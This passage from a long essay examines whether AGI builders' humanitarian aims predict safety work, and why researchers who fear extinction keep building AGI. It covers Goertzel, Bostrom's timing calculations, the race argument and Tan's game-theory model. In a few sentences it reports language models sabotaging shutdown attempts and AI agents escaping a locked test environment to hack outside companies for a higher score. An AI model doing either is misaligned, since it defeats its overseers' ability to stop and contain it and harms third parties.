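Half of the humanitarian projects were active or moderate on safety, compared with about a third of the others. With so few projects, a gap of that size could be due to chance. The gap also came mostly from companies, where 14 of 24 humanitarian projects engaged with safety, compared with 5 of 18 others. At universities, 2 of 6 humanitarian projects and 3 of 7 others did.

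The gap among companies may partly reflect how much they put on their websites. Of the 18 without a humanitarian goal, 12 had stated no goal at all, and a company that writes little about its purpose probably writes little about safety either.

Three of the four dismissive projects had humanitarian goals. One was HTM, a project of the company Numenta, which bases its AI on a theory of the human brain. Its leader, Jeffrey Hawkins, has written that humanity's survival may depend on building truly intelligent machines, and that he doesn't "see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity."

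Public statements are weak evidence of what a project wants or does. Only 3 of the 45 projects at for-profit companies said they wanted to make a profit, but others must have wanted to as well. A company could hide recklessness behind a responsible image, or do safety work without announcing it. Some of the sorting was also generous. CommAI, a Facebook project, counted as moderate on safety because Facebook had helped found an industry group that expressed concern about safety, although CommAI showed no direct involvement.

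The field has also changed a lot since 2020, when Anthropic didn't exist and two of the four largest projects were attempts to simulate brains. A "large" project then had about 50 or more full-time staff. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out most work on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading systems, because there was too much to survey project by project. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now all say they want to benefit humanity, and all employ safety researchers, so comparing them can't show whether the goal leads to the safety work.

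### Caution

A humanitarian goal gives people a reason for caution that an intellectual goal lacks. Someone who builds AGI to cure diseases hasn't succeeded until patients recover, and fails if the machine kills them, whereas someone who builds it to find out how intelligence works has succeeded once the machine works.

Big Mother, a British nonprofit in the 2020 inventory, was unusually patient for this reason. It wanted to build a superintelligent machine that all of humanity would own and that would satisfy people's preferences as fully and equally as possible. It said on its website that the project might last 50 to 100 years, or longer if safety required it.

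But wanting to protect people makes researchers cautious only if they believe there is a threat. Hawkins saw none, so for him extra precautions would only have delayed the benefits. Researchers' stated goals therefore predict little about their safety work, because caution depends just as much on what they believe about disputed factual questions, such as whether AI will resist correction.

The same goal can also push one organisation towards both caution and speed. GoodAI, a company in Prague, had a dedicated safety team and insisted that building AGI was not a race. But its mission was to develop safe general AI "as fast as possible" to help humanity and understand the universe.

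### Reassurance

Good intentions can also make people feel safer than they are. The inventory's clearest example is Susaro, a small company that wanted to advance human and planetary welfare. Susaro said its design would make it virtually impossible for its systems to become unfriendly, and its leader called a class of AI doomsday scenarios logically incoherent. The inventory lists the company as active on safety because it planned to build safety into its systems.

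Goertzel gave a much more careful defence of building AGI without a guarantee of safety. His opponents were at the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, where he had been director of research and was still an adviser. After he wrote about his own project, OpenCog, some of their supporters told him they hoped it would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody, and he replied in a 2010 blog post.

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) describes the "Scary Idea" as the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He says he has never seen a clear argument for it, so he assembles one from four premises he has often heard.

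| Premise | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A random mind from the space of all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans | Reasonably plausible, but he isn't convinced |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them | Human values have changed throughout history and take many forms, so they are probably robust |
| Once AGI reaches a certain level, it will probably improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it | Possible, but very unlikely until an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and progress to that point will be fairly gradual |
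| Such a takeoff will probably end badly unless it starts from a provably friendly design | Nobody knows yet, but experiments with early AGIs will help to show what the odds depend on |

His answer about values is the weakest. Human values have survived a lot of change, but always in people, who share a biology that makes them care about things like pain and company. An AGI could have most of those values and lack one that matters. He also didn't mention a problem with the first premise, that developers don't choose minds at random. They train systems on human writing and select the ones that behave well. That should improve the odds, though it doesn't show by how much.

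Goertzel also doubted that anybody could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a real machine would rest on today's physics, which might turn out to be wrong. It would need a mathematically exact definition of "friendly", but people understand friendliness mostly through experience. He suspected that any system that could become highly intelligent with a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable.

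So he proposed learning by doing. Researchers would build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, lab assistants and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. They would teach these AGIs human values mainly by interacting with them. Once researchers had a solid theory, humanity would decide together whether to build something superhuman, pause, or create an AI "nanny" to keep watch.

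Developers have since followed the first half of this plan. They built increasingly general systems without any proof of safety and learned a lot from studying them, including that some language models sabotage attempts to switch them off. The second half has not happened, because humanity has no institution that could make the decision he described. The plan also assumes that what researchers learn from weaker systems will hold for much stronger ones, which Yudkowsky disputes.

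Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, and said he had no strong sense of how likely a good outcome was if an apparently friendly AGI took off. He worried more about malicious people using early AGIs for mass destruction. He complained that his critics had shown that a disaster was possible and then treated it as likely.

Goertzel and his critics also wanted the same things. He and Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's director, began their debate by agreeing that involuntary death is bad, that the right technology could prevent it, and that humanity is on a risky course in general (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). They agreed on these points even though Goertzel was building AGI and the researchers at Muehlhauser's institute had chosen not to.

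### Does greater intelligence bring better morals?

A more ambitious reassurance is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be good whatever its makers did. Goertzel thought intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages "squashing other sentiences", but he was no more certain of this than of the opposite. Even Yudkowsky once expected superintelligence to be benevolent.

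The idea has some appeal because moral progress has often depended on reasoning, as when people noticed that their excuses for slavery contradicted principles they already held. A mind that reasoned better might notice more such contradictions. If there are moral truths, it might also discover them, as it might mathematical truths.

The main argument against relying on intelligence to make an AI ethical is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. A good con artist understands what the victim loves and fears, and uses that knowledge to steal. Similarly, an AI could know more about ethics than any philosopher and treat it as useful information about how people behave.

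Someone who believes in moral truths could reply that a fully rational being would want to act on them. Even if that is true, an AI could lack this demanding kind of rationality and still be excellent at science, strategy and persuasion, which are the abilities that would make it dangerous.

The thesis doesn't show that developers are likely to build a brilliant AI with terrible goals, since careful training may produce good ones. But the developers' good intentions affect the AI's goals only if they choose the right training and it works. The agent that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing dry tomatoes didn't do so because its designers had bad intentions.

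In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) takes the hopeful view seriously but finds little comfort in it. Van Belle considers how a conscious artificial superintelligence might judge people, proposes eight moral principles it might follow, and gives each a confidence level, but admits that there is no evidence for any of them.

The paper assigns low confidence to the principle that morality rises with consciousness. Van Belle objects that power corrupts and an AI could become very powerful without becoming more conscious. The paper explicitly does not assume that intelligence and morality go together. It assigns high confidence to the claim that superintelligences would vary more in their morals than people do, so the good ones might be better than we can imagine and the bad ones much worse.

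Van Belle also has low confidence that a superintelligence would favour its own family. People care for their parents partly because of evolution and culture, and an AI may feel no such duty towards the species that made it. But Van Belle has high confidence that it would put its own needs ahead of ours, just as people put their own needs ahead of animals'. If so, even a fairly moral superintelligence might treat people only about as well as people treat animals.

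Van Belle still thinks that developers' conduct matters, and suggests training AI mostly on morally good material, rewarding it instead of punishing it, and using clean energy and fair labour. Van Belle also argues that projects with beneficial aims will probably give AGI a better moral starting point than purely commercial ones. But in Van Belle's view, an AI's morals may later move far from that starting point, and a morally enlightened superintelligence could even grow out of a military system. Both claims weaken the link between developers' intentions and the morals their AI ends up with.

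### Haste

Goertzel ended his post with an argument for hurrying. One commenter had told him that anyone who went ahead with AGI without being completely sure it was safe was "committing the Holocaust". He answered that his view was nearly the reverse, and that people who held back beneficial AGI over speculative worries were "killing my grandma". The wording was a joke, but he meant the argument seriously because he expected AGI to cure diseases and greatly extend human life.

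A simple calculation shows how strong this argument is. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%. Suppose AGI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, unless it killed everyone. Waiting a year would give the average person a 0.76% chance of dying before AGI arrived. For people now alive, waiting would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

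The threshold depends on the initial risk. If AGI built today had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the average person would have a 90% chance of surviving. If AGI were built a year later, that person's chance would be 99.24%, the chance of living through the year, multiplied by the chance that AGI then went well. Waiting therefore improves the average person's chance of survival if the risk falls below about 9.3%, a cut of 0.69 percentage points. This is slightly less than 0.76 points because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

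This sum can also favour waiting. At the same death rate, about 7% of people would die during a ten-year delay. Somebody who puts the risk at 25%, the median among the safety leaders surveyed in 2026, should still accept that delay if it would bring the risk below about 19%. So the disagreement is partly about how quickly safety research makes progress, and people who expect almost no progress have less reason to wait.

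The assumption that AGI would end all deaths at once also strongly favours haste. The threshold would fall by about half if AGI prevented only half of those deaths, and further if specialised AI could provide many of the same cures without the danger.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes a more detailed version of this argument, which surprised some readers because Bostrom's earlier work did much to spread concern about existential risk. He compares building AGI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, whereas critics compare it to Russian roulette. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too.

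He first compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, he says, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

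This result shows the problem with judging the choice by average lifespan alone. At a 96% risk, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, but everyone would almost certainly die immediately. Few patients would agree to that operation. The acceptable risk also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would drop to 33%.

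Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk when waiting could reduce it. In his fuller model, safety research gradually makes superintelligence less dangerous while people go on dying of ordinary causes. If the initial risk is low, the best choice is usually to launch as soon as possible. If it is higher, the best delay is typically a few years, and less than ten. The case for launching early is stronger when safety research progresses very fast, because most of the danger is soon gone, or very slowly, because waiting is then nearly useless. If the danger is extreme and safety research achieves almost nothing, the best choice is never to launch.

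Bostrom's conclusions also change with what people value. Someone who cares less about distant years than near ones should usually wait longer, because most of the extra centuries count for little. Someone who expects life after superintelligence to be much better should wait less. For many combinations of assumptions, he favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

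The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but a company that builds superintelligence puts everybody at risk, including people who would rather keep the 40 years. Its researchers don't gain those people's consent by wanting to save them.

Some readers took the paper as a general case for going ahead with superintelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in his newsletter (*Import AI 445*, 2026) under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's support for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so he has more to gain from anti-ageing medicine than most researchers at AI companies, but he worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he turns 65.

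### Counting future generations

Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people alive now. In a note on the forum version, he says he had also planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, but left that out because the paper was already long. In the discussion of the paper, he adds that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach.

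Counting future generations can justify much longer delays. Suppose humanity could last another billion years if it survives. A year's delay would then lose one billionth of that future, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it. On these numbers, the cut would justify a delay of up to ten million years. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2003 and now summarises it as the view that even very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk.

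Nobody could wait ten million years, because something else might destroy humanity first. For someone who mainly cares about humanity's survival, that risk is the reason not to wait. If it were 0.1% a year, such a person would accept a year's delay whenever the delay cut the risk from AGI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Counting only people now alive, the threshold was 0.76 percentage points. Two researchers could therefore be equally committed to benefiting humanity, agree on every probability, and still disagree about whether to wait, because only one of them counts people who haven't been born.

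Concern for the future can also support some speed, because a long wait is riskier if other dangers are growing or AGI could protect humanity from them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares the danger of launching AGI with the danger of continuing without it. It finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept an even higher one. Better safety techniques might therefore not make the world safer, since such people could respond by launching sooner.

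Someone who wants to save everyone now alive may reason much like someone who only wants to save themselves. Both compare the risk of death while waiting for safer AGI with the risk of death in a catastrophe. A selfish researcher's answer depends on age. One with a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year should wait even for a small improvement in safety, while one with a 5% chance should wait only for a large one. A researcher trying to save people now alive and one trying to escape their own death could therefore both choose to hurry, so that choice alone wouldn't show which of them was trying to benefit humanity.

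## Why do researchers who fear extinction keep building AGI?

Researchers who fear extinction but build AGI anyway mostly say that someone will build it whatever they do, so careful people should build it first. This argument works only if these researchers are more careful than their rivals and don't speed up the race much. Others say that they can do more for safety inside a frontier lab than outside, that the benefits justify the risk, or that nothing would change if they quit.

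### Ten years of warnings

In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (quoted by the blogger awestover in *AI xrisk*). He expressed this fear before OpenAI existed, and three months later he told Elon Musk in an email that someone other than Google should develop AI first.

In May 2023, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who lead OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed too. Critics replied that AI companies benefit when people think their products are that powerful, and that some signatories were still funding the research. The statement gave no probability and did not call for a halt to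 AGI development, so signing it committed the three leaders to very little.

On 3 June 2026, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules for AI. The next day, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Within days, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for an international body that could slow development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

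On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### The July letter

A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison reports 1,324 signatories.

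A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the day of publication, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About a quarter signed anonymously. Those who gave their names include Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Anthropic and Meta AI, all of whom have a large say in how fast their companies move. According to the letter, they don't slow down on their own because every company and country is under intense pressure not to.

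Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, so it wasn't a rebellion. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories asked for mechanisms that the world could use later, not a slowdown now.

Their comments, which akrolsmir also copied, show that they signed for different reasons. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, said he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Swante Scholz at Google worried that his own company was making existential catastrophe more likely. But Jeremy Hadfield at Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Dylan Moore at OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. So the signatures show wide support for being able to slow down, but not how many signatories expect a catastrophe.

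### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was one of the people who signed as an Anthropic employee. He resigned on 8 September, after four months at the company. Over three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so his job had been to make AI more capable.

Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives say so more openly in private than in the press. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". He said many people at OpenAI hadn't understood what was at stake. TechSpot quotes him as saying that people at Anthropic had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

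Two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He described the risk from existing models as low, GDN Online reports.

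Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers, who would misuse the technology or build it less safely. He said that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and that he stays because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely.

Marks and Coxon both said that the most senior people are the most worried. Nobody has surveyed lab staff in a way that could confirm this, and two people at one company can't represent the industry. Hubinger and Marks are better evidence than Coxon of how someone can fear AGI and keep building it, since they believe the danger is real and still work at the company.

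Fortune (2026) counted at least four such warnings since 2023 from people more senior than Coxon. Alex Turner, one of the safety researchers McLean interviewed, had left Google DeepMind in June over similar concerns, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. Coxon's post reached a larger audience than the earlier warnings, with more than 100 million views within days.

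### The race argument

Anthropic, the lab that talks most about danger, explained why it exists in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It would have preferred AI to advance over centuries, but wrote that it had to prepare for the faster progress it expected. It argued that an organisation that puts safety first has to build the most capable models, because safety researchers need access to them. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic made the argument more bluntly in the guidelines it published for its Claude models in January 2026. As Business Today (2026) summarises them, powerful AI is coming regardless, so developers focused on safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to less cautious rivals.

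The argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build AGI whether or not we do.
2. We are more careful than the others.
3. Being at the frontier lets us do better safety research and influence other companies and governments.
4. Our joining does not speed up the race much.

Any single lab can plausibly claim that others will build AGI if it doesn't, because several companies in the United States and China are working on it. But when a lab keeps building for this reason, the other labs cite it as a reason to keep building too. If all the labs that would rather go slowly stopped together, AGI might arrive much later.

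The claim to be more careful is hard to check, and nearly everyone makes it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) collects versions from Amodei, Altman and Musk, who can't all be more careful than one another. Coxon, who had every reason to criticise Anthropic, told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he hadn't seen it compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, though he expected the pressure to result in cut corners. But Anthropic did abandon one of its voluntary safety commitments in February 2026, according to TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. You would expect this if racing makes careful labs less careful.

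Evidence of Anthropic's influence is easier to find. Anthropic called publicly for the option to pause, OpenAI soon made a similar call, and nearly half of the July letter's first signatories worked at Anthropic. But OpenAI may have had its own reasons, and none of this slowed anyone down. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak objects that the company never explained why other labs would take notice of its safety work. He also found no discussion of the strong incentives to speed up that the company's founders, funders and employees would face.

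Anthropic recognised that it might speed up the race. It wrote in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, and that it had used the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once other companies' public models were nearly as capable. A company that stays slightly behind its rivals gives them little reason to hurry, but Anthropic can no longer defend itself this way because its models are now among the most capable in the world.

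The history of the labs also counts against the fourth premise, because each group that wanted safer AI added another competitor. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they distrusted Google. People who distrusted OpenAI's leaders then left to start Anthropic, and Musk later founded xAI, which he presented as a corrective to OpenAI and Google.

### What the numbers require

Suppose a rival working alone would certainly build AGI, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. You are more careful, and your AGI would carry a 10% risk. If you join the race and have a 50% chance of winning, the average risk is 15%, so joining seems to cut the risk by a quarter.

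But competition may make both of you hurry. If it multiplied both risks by 1.2, the average would rise from 15% to 18%, still below the 20% risk if you stay out. If it multiplied them by 1.5, the average would be 22.5%, and staying out would have been safer. Joining helps only if the added racing raises both risks by less than a third, since an increase of a third would bring the average to 20%.

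That margin depends heavily on the starting assumptions:

| Change to the example | Average risk if you join, before any added racing | Joining helps if racing multiplies the risks by less than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 1.33 |
| You win only one time in five | 18% | 1.11 |
| Your own risk is really 18% | 19% | 1.05 |
| You are no more careful than the rival | 20% | 1.00 |
| Your influence cuts the rival's risk to 16% | 13% | 1.54 |
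| Without you, there is a 30% chance that nobody builds AGI | 15%, against 14% if you stay out | 0.93 |

In the last case, joining is a mistake even if it doesn't speed up the race. The argument can also fail if labs overestimate how careful they are. A lab that believes its risk is 10% when it is really 18% will think joining is justified even if it speeds up the race a good deal, when it is justified only if it speeds up the race hardly at all.

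The argument gets weaker each time someone acts on it. Suppose you join and the race multiplies the risks by 1.2, so that yours becomes 12%, the rival's 24% and the average 18%, which is still lower than if you had stayed out. A third lab, exactly as careful as you, now makes the same case for joining. If all three are equally likely to win, the average falls to 16% before any added racing. But if the third lab's entry also multiplies the risks by 1.2, the average becomes 19.2%, which is higher than before it joined.

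Nobody knows the real multiplier, and the example treats AGI as a single event with one winner, though several labs might build it within months of one another. The example still shows what a lab has to believe about its own effect on the race, and how small that effect must be when the lab is only slightly more careful than the rest.

### A game in which fear doesn't slow anyone down

Tan's paper uses game theory to ask whether a large enough danger would make competitors hold back. The model has two players, which could be countries or companies. The first to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader pays a development cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is aligned and is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

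Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The choice therefore doesn't depend on how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose AGI is worth 100, costs 10 to develop, and has an 80% chance of being aligned, and the follower gets nothing.

| | Catastrophe costs each player 1,000 | Catastrophe costs each player 10,000 |
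|---|---|---|
| You deploy first | −130 | −1,930 |
| Your rival deploys first | −200 | −2,000 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Deploying first beats following by 70 in both columns, although both players would be better off if nobody deployed. The "suicide region" is Tan's term for the values of *V* at which each player prefers to go first even though deployment has a negative expected payoff. In this example, players race once AGI is worth more than 12.5. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000, deployment has a positive expected payoff only if AGI is worth more than 262.5, and if it would cost 10,000, only above 2,512.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region without making anyone less willing to race.

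Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch its missiles can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to strike. In the AGI game, holding back doesn't protect you, because your rival's mistake kills you too.

The danger does affect players who think they are more careful than their rivals, by making them race harder. If you expect to align AGI with 90% probability and your rival with only 80%, the benefit of deploying first increases by the ten-point difference times *D*. Tan calls this increase the "saviour premium". It is 100 when *D* is 1,000, as much as AGI itself is worth in the example, and 1,000 when *D* is 10,000. You would then rather go first even if AGI had no commercial value. The players most afraid of catastrophe can therefore have the strongest reason to race, which matches Coxon's description of Anthropic.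 If both players believe they are the more careful one, both speed up, even though at least one of them is wrong.

These results depend mainly on the assumption that your rival will go ahead if you hold back. If your restraint led your rival to hold back too, you would be choosing between 0 and −130, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which players choose before the race begins, and cooperation can be stable if misalignment would harm a player more than being first would benefit it. Tan argues that it is too late for that because the race has already started. But labs still make decisions about training and release every month, and each can see much of what the others do, so they may have more chances to respond to one another than Tan allows by assuming a single final decision.

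Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower got half of *V*, neither player would gain by going first. In the example, the suicide region disappears once the follower's share reaches about 49%, so a promise to share a small part of the profits wouldn't be enough. Tan's other remedy is to make the leader liable for unsafe deployment, with a penalty as large as the harm to both players. The penalty would have to deter the leader beforehand, because nobody could collect damages after an extinction.

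Tan predicts that smaller disasters won't stop the race, because the prize for winning stays the same. Events in 2026 fit that prediction fairly well. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised hacking. But on 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

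Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, doubts that the labs are playing this kind of game. He told Robert Wiblin that people are wrong to think everyone in AI wishes they could slow down, because too many of the players don't believe in the risk or don't care about it. He thinks those players would be pleased if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. A player in Tan's game who was sure of alignment would expect to gain 90 by deploying, and would want to deploy even if everyone else promised to wait.

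If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic's restraint would achieve little, and so would a voluntary agreement. The July letter suggests he is partly wrong, because research leaders at several competing labs signed it. But the people who most want to race probably didn't sign, and a few of them would be enough to keep the race going.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even without a race, a technology that any one group can build is more likely to appear than it should be. Tan credits Bostrom and colleagues (2016) with naming this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several groups can each take a step that affects everyone, and each decides separately whether the step is wise. If the step is harmful but hard to judge, most groups may correctly decide against it, but it still happens if just one misjudges it.

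Suppose building AGI now would be a mistake, and each of five groups has a 20% chance of thinking otherwise. If they judge independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one goes ahead, even if all five are equally well-meaning and well-informed. If they agreed to act only when a majority was in favour, that chance would be about 6%. In reality, AI researchers read the same papers and often change jobs between labs, so their mistakes are probably not independent, and the gap between the two figures would be smaller.

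The curse also affects who starts a lab. People who overestimate their own carefulness are more likely to start one for safety's sake, so existing labs may be less careful than their founders believe.

Tan treats the saviour premium as a form of this curse, but the two differ in who acts. In the original curse, the groups that judge correctly stay out, and a group that misjudges does the damage. The race argument gives the cautious groups a reason to join as well. They can believe that nobody should build AGI yet and still build it, because they expect someone else to build it anyway.

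### Working on safety from the inside

Marks can defend his own job without the race argument. A safety researcher can think Anthropic shouldn't exist and still think that, since it does, someone should try to make its models safe. Carlsmith, who also fears a catastrophe, left Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic decide how Claude should behave. According to a forum summary of his post, he argued, with some uncertainty, that this might be the most useful thing he could do. He also promised to leave if his view of the risk or of his own impact called for it.

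The case for working inside an AI lab is strongest for work that outsiders can't do, such as testing models before release. Karnofsky adds that a lab can develop safety measures that require few resources, which its competitors then adopt. Measures that require almost no resources can spread even among companies that don't worry about extinction.

Critics reply that safety work can also help a lab sell its models. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, when it described a long debate over whether training AI with human feedback had "really" been safety research, since it also made AI more valuable. Anthropic answered that later safety methods built on it. Both sides may be right, because a method can make today's models safer and also speed the development of more dangerous ones. Having safety researchers on staff may also reassure colleagues, customers and governments more than the results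 justify.

This defence doesn't cover everyone at a lab. Coxon worked on pretraining, and most people who build frontier models don't do safety research. They can say that safety researchers need capable models to study, but that reply depends on the race argument, which assumes that the lab's own progress doesn't speed up everyone else.

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that if alignment turned out to be essentially unsolvable, its role would be to gather the evidence and warn the world, so that dangerous AI could be prevented. It has partly done so, through its call for the option to pause and its employees' warnings. But it said such evidence might appear suddenly and be hard to spot, and it hasn't said publicly what evidence would make it stop on its own. Hubinger admitted that the company isn't clearly on track, but that doesn't establish how far off track it would have to be before it stopped.

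Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, chose to influence the lab from its board. He joined the board and safety committee the week Coxon resigned. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die". He also said he shared the fear that AI could enter a rapid cycle of self-improvement.

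Joining the board of a company you fear is easier to defend than training its models, because a director doesn't build anything and may be able to stop a release. But having a respected critic on the board also helps the company's reputation. Whether joining is justified depends on whether the board would ever overrule the executives with billions of dollars at stake, and the public will probably find out only if the board does so.

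### A small risk and a large benefit

Some researchers would build AGI even if nobody else were trying to, because they think cures, longer lives and an end to poverty are worth a 10% chance of catastrophe. Their position differs from the race argument. A researcher who is only racing should be willing to stop if every other lab did, whereas one who is building AGI for its benefits should continue unless waiting would make it much safer.

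Axios points out that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Defenders of building AGI can answer with Bostrom's comparison to surgery for a fatal disease, but passengers and patients can both refuse the risk, while people exposed to the risk from AGI cannot.

The numbers people give also don't all refer to extinction. Amodei told Axios that there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that humanity survives. Karnofsky puts the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if humanity stays reckless, but he thinks humanity is taking far more risk than it should. He works at a lab because he hopes to reduce that risk, not because he thinks the benefits justify it.

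### "It's happening anyway"

A single researcher can also argue that quitting would achieve nothing. Suppose 5,000 researchers contribute equally to a project that takes five years. If one of them left, AGI would arrive about nine hours later. If the lab found a replacement who could do nine-tenths of the work, the delay would be less than an hour.

A 10% chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 820 million expected deaths, or 164,000 for each of 5,000 researchers. One resignation wouldn't necessarily save 164,000 people, because the danger might hardly change. But "my part is tiny" is a weak excuse when the total harm is so large. If all 5,000 researchers reason that leaving alone makes no difference, nobody leaves, even though leaving together would make an enormous difference.

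Coxon ended his post by asking lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. His departure probably didn't delay AGI, but it prompted Hubinger and Marks to speak publicly and brought the danger to the attention of millions of people. A resignation can have far more influence than the work it interrupts, though later resignations will probably have less as the public gets used to them.

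If only the most worried people quit, the labs will also employ a higher share of people who aren't worried, and fewer people will oppose the next risky release. This is a reasonable argument for staying, but it would justify staying at almost any company, however reckless. To be more than an excuse, it needs a limit, such as Carlsmith's promise to leave if the facts change.

The writer Cal Newport drew a harsher conclusion from Hubinger's post in his essay *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He argued that someone who sincerely believes their employer's product might kill everyone can't treat this as an interesting probability and go back to work. Other critics gave Axios a more cynical explanation, that the companies are exaggerating the danger to raise their value and attract regulation that suits them. The two criticisms can't both apply to the same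 person, because Newport's charge is serious only if the researchers mean what they say.

### Can the labs agree on limits?

If the labs could agree to slow down together, the race argument would be much weaker, because their leaders could no longer say that companies keeping to the agreement would build AGI anyway. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to immediately adopt a shared framework for pacing development, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). Soon afterwards, Pachocki wrote that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that might cover every company, Nolan reports.

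Signatories of the July letter raised several practical problems in the comments that akrolsmir copied. Brandon Houghton at OpenAI warned that if the rules covered only public models, the most advanced capabilities might move into private systems that outsiders couldn't examine. Luke Drago at Thinking Machines feared that many slowdown plans would leave control of AI in a few hands. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wanted any framework to rest on measured risk rather than arbitrary thresholds.

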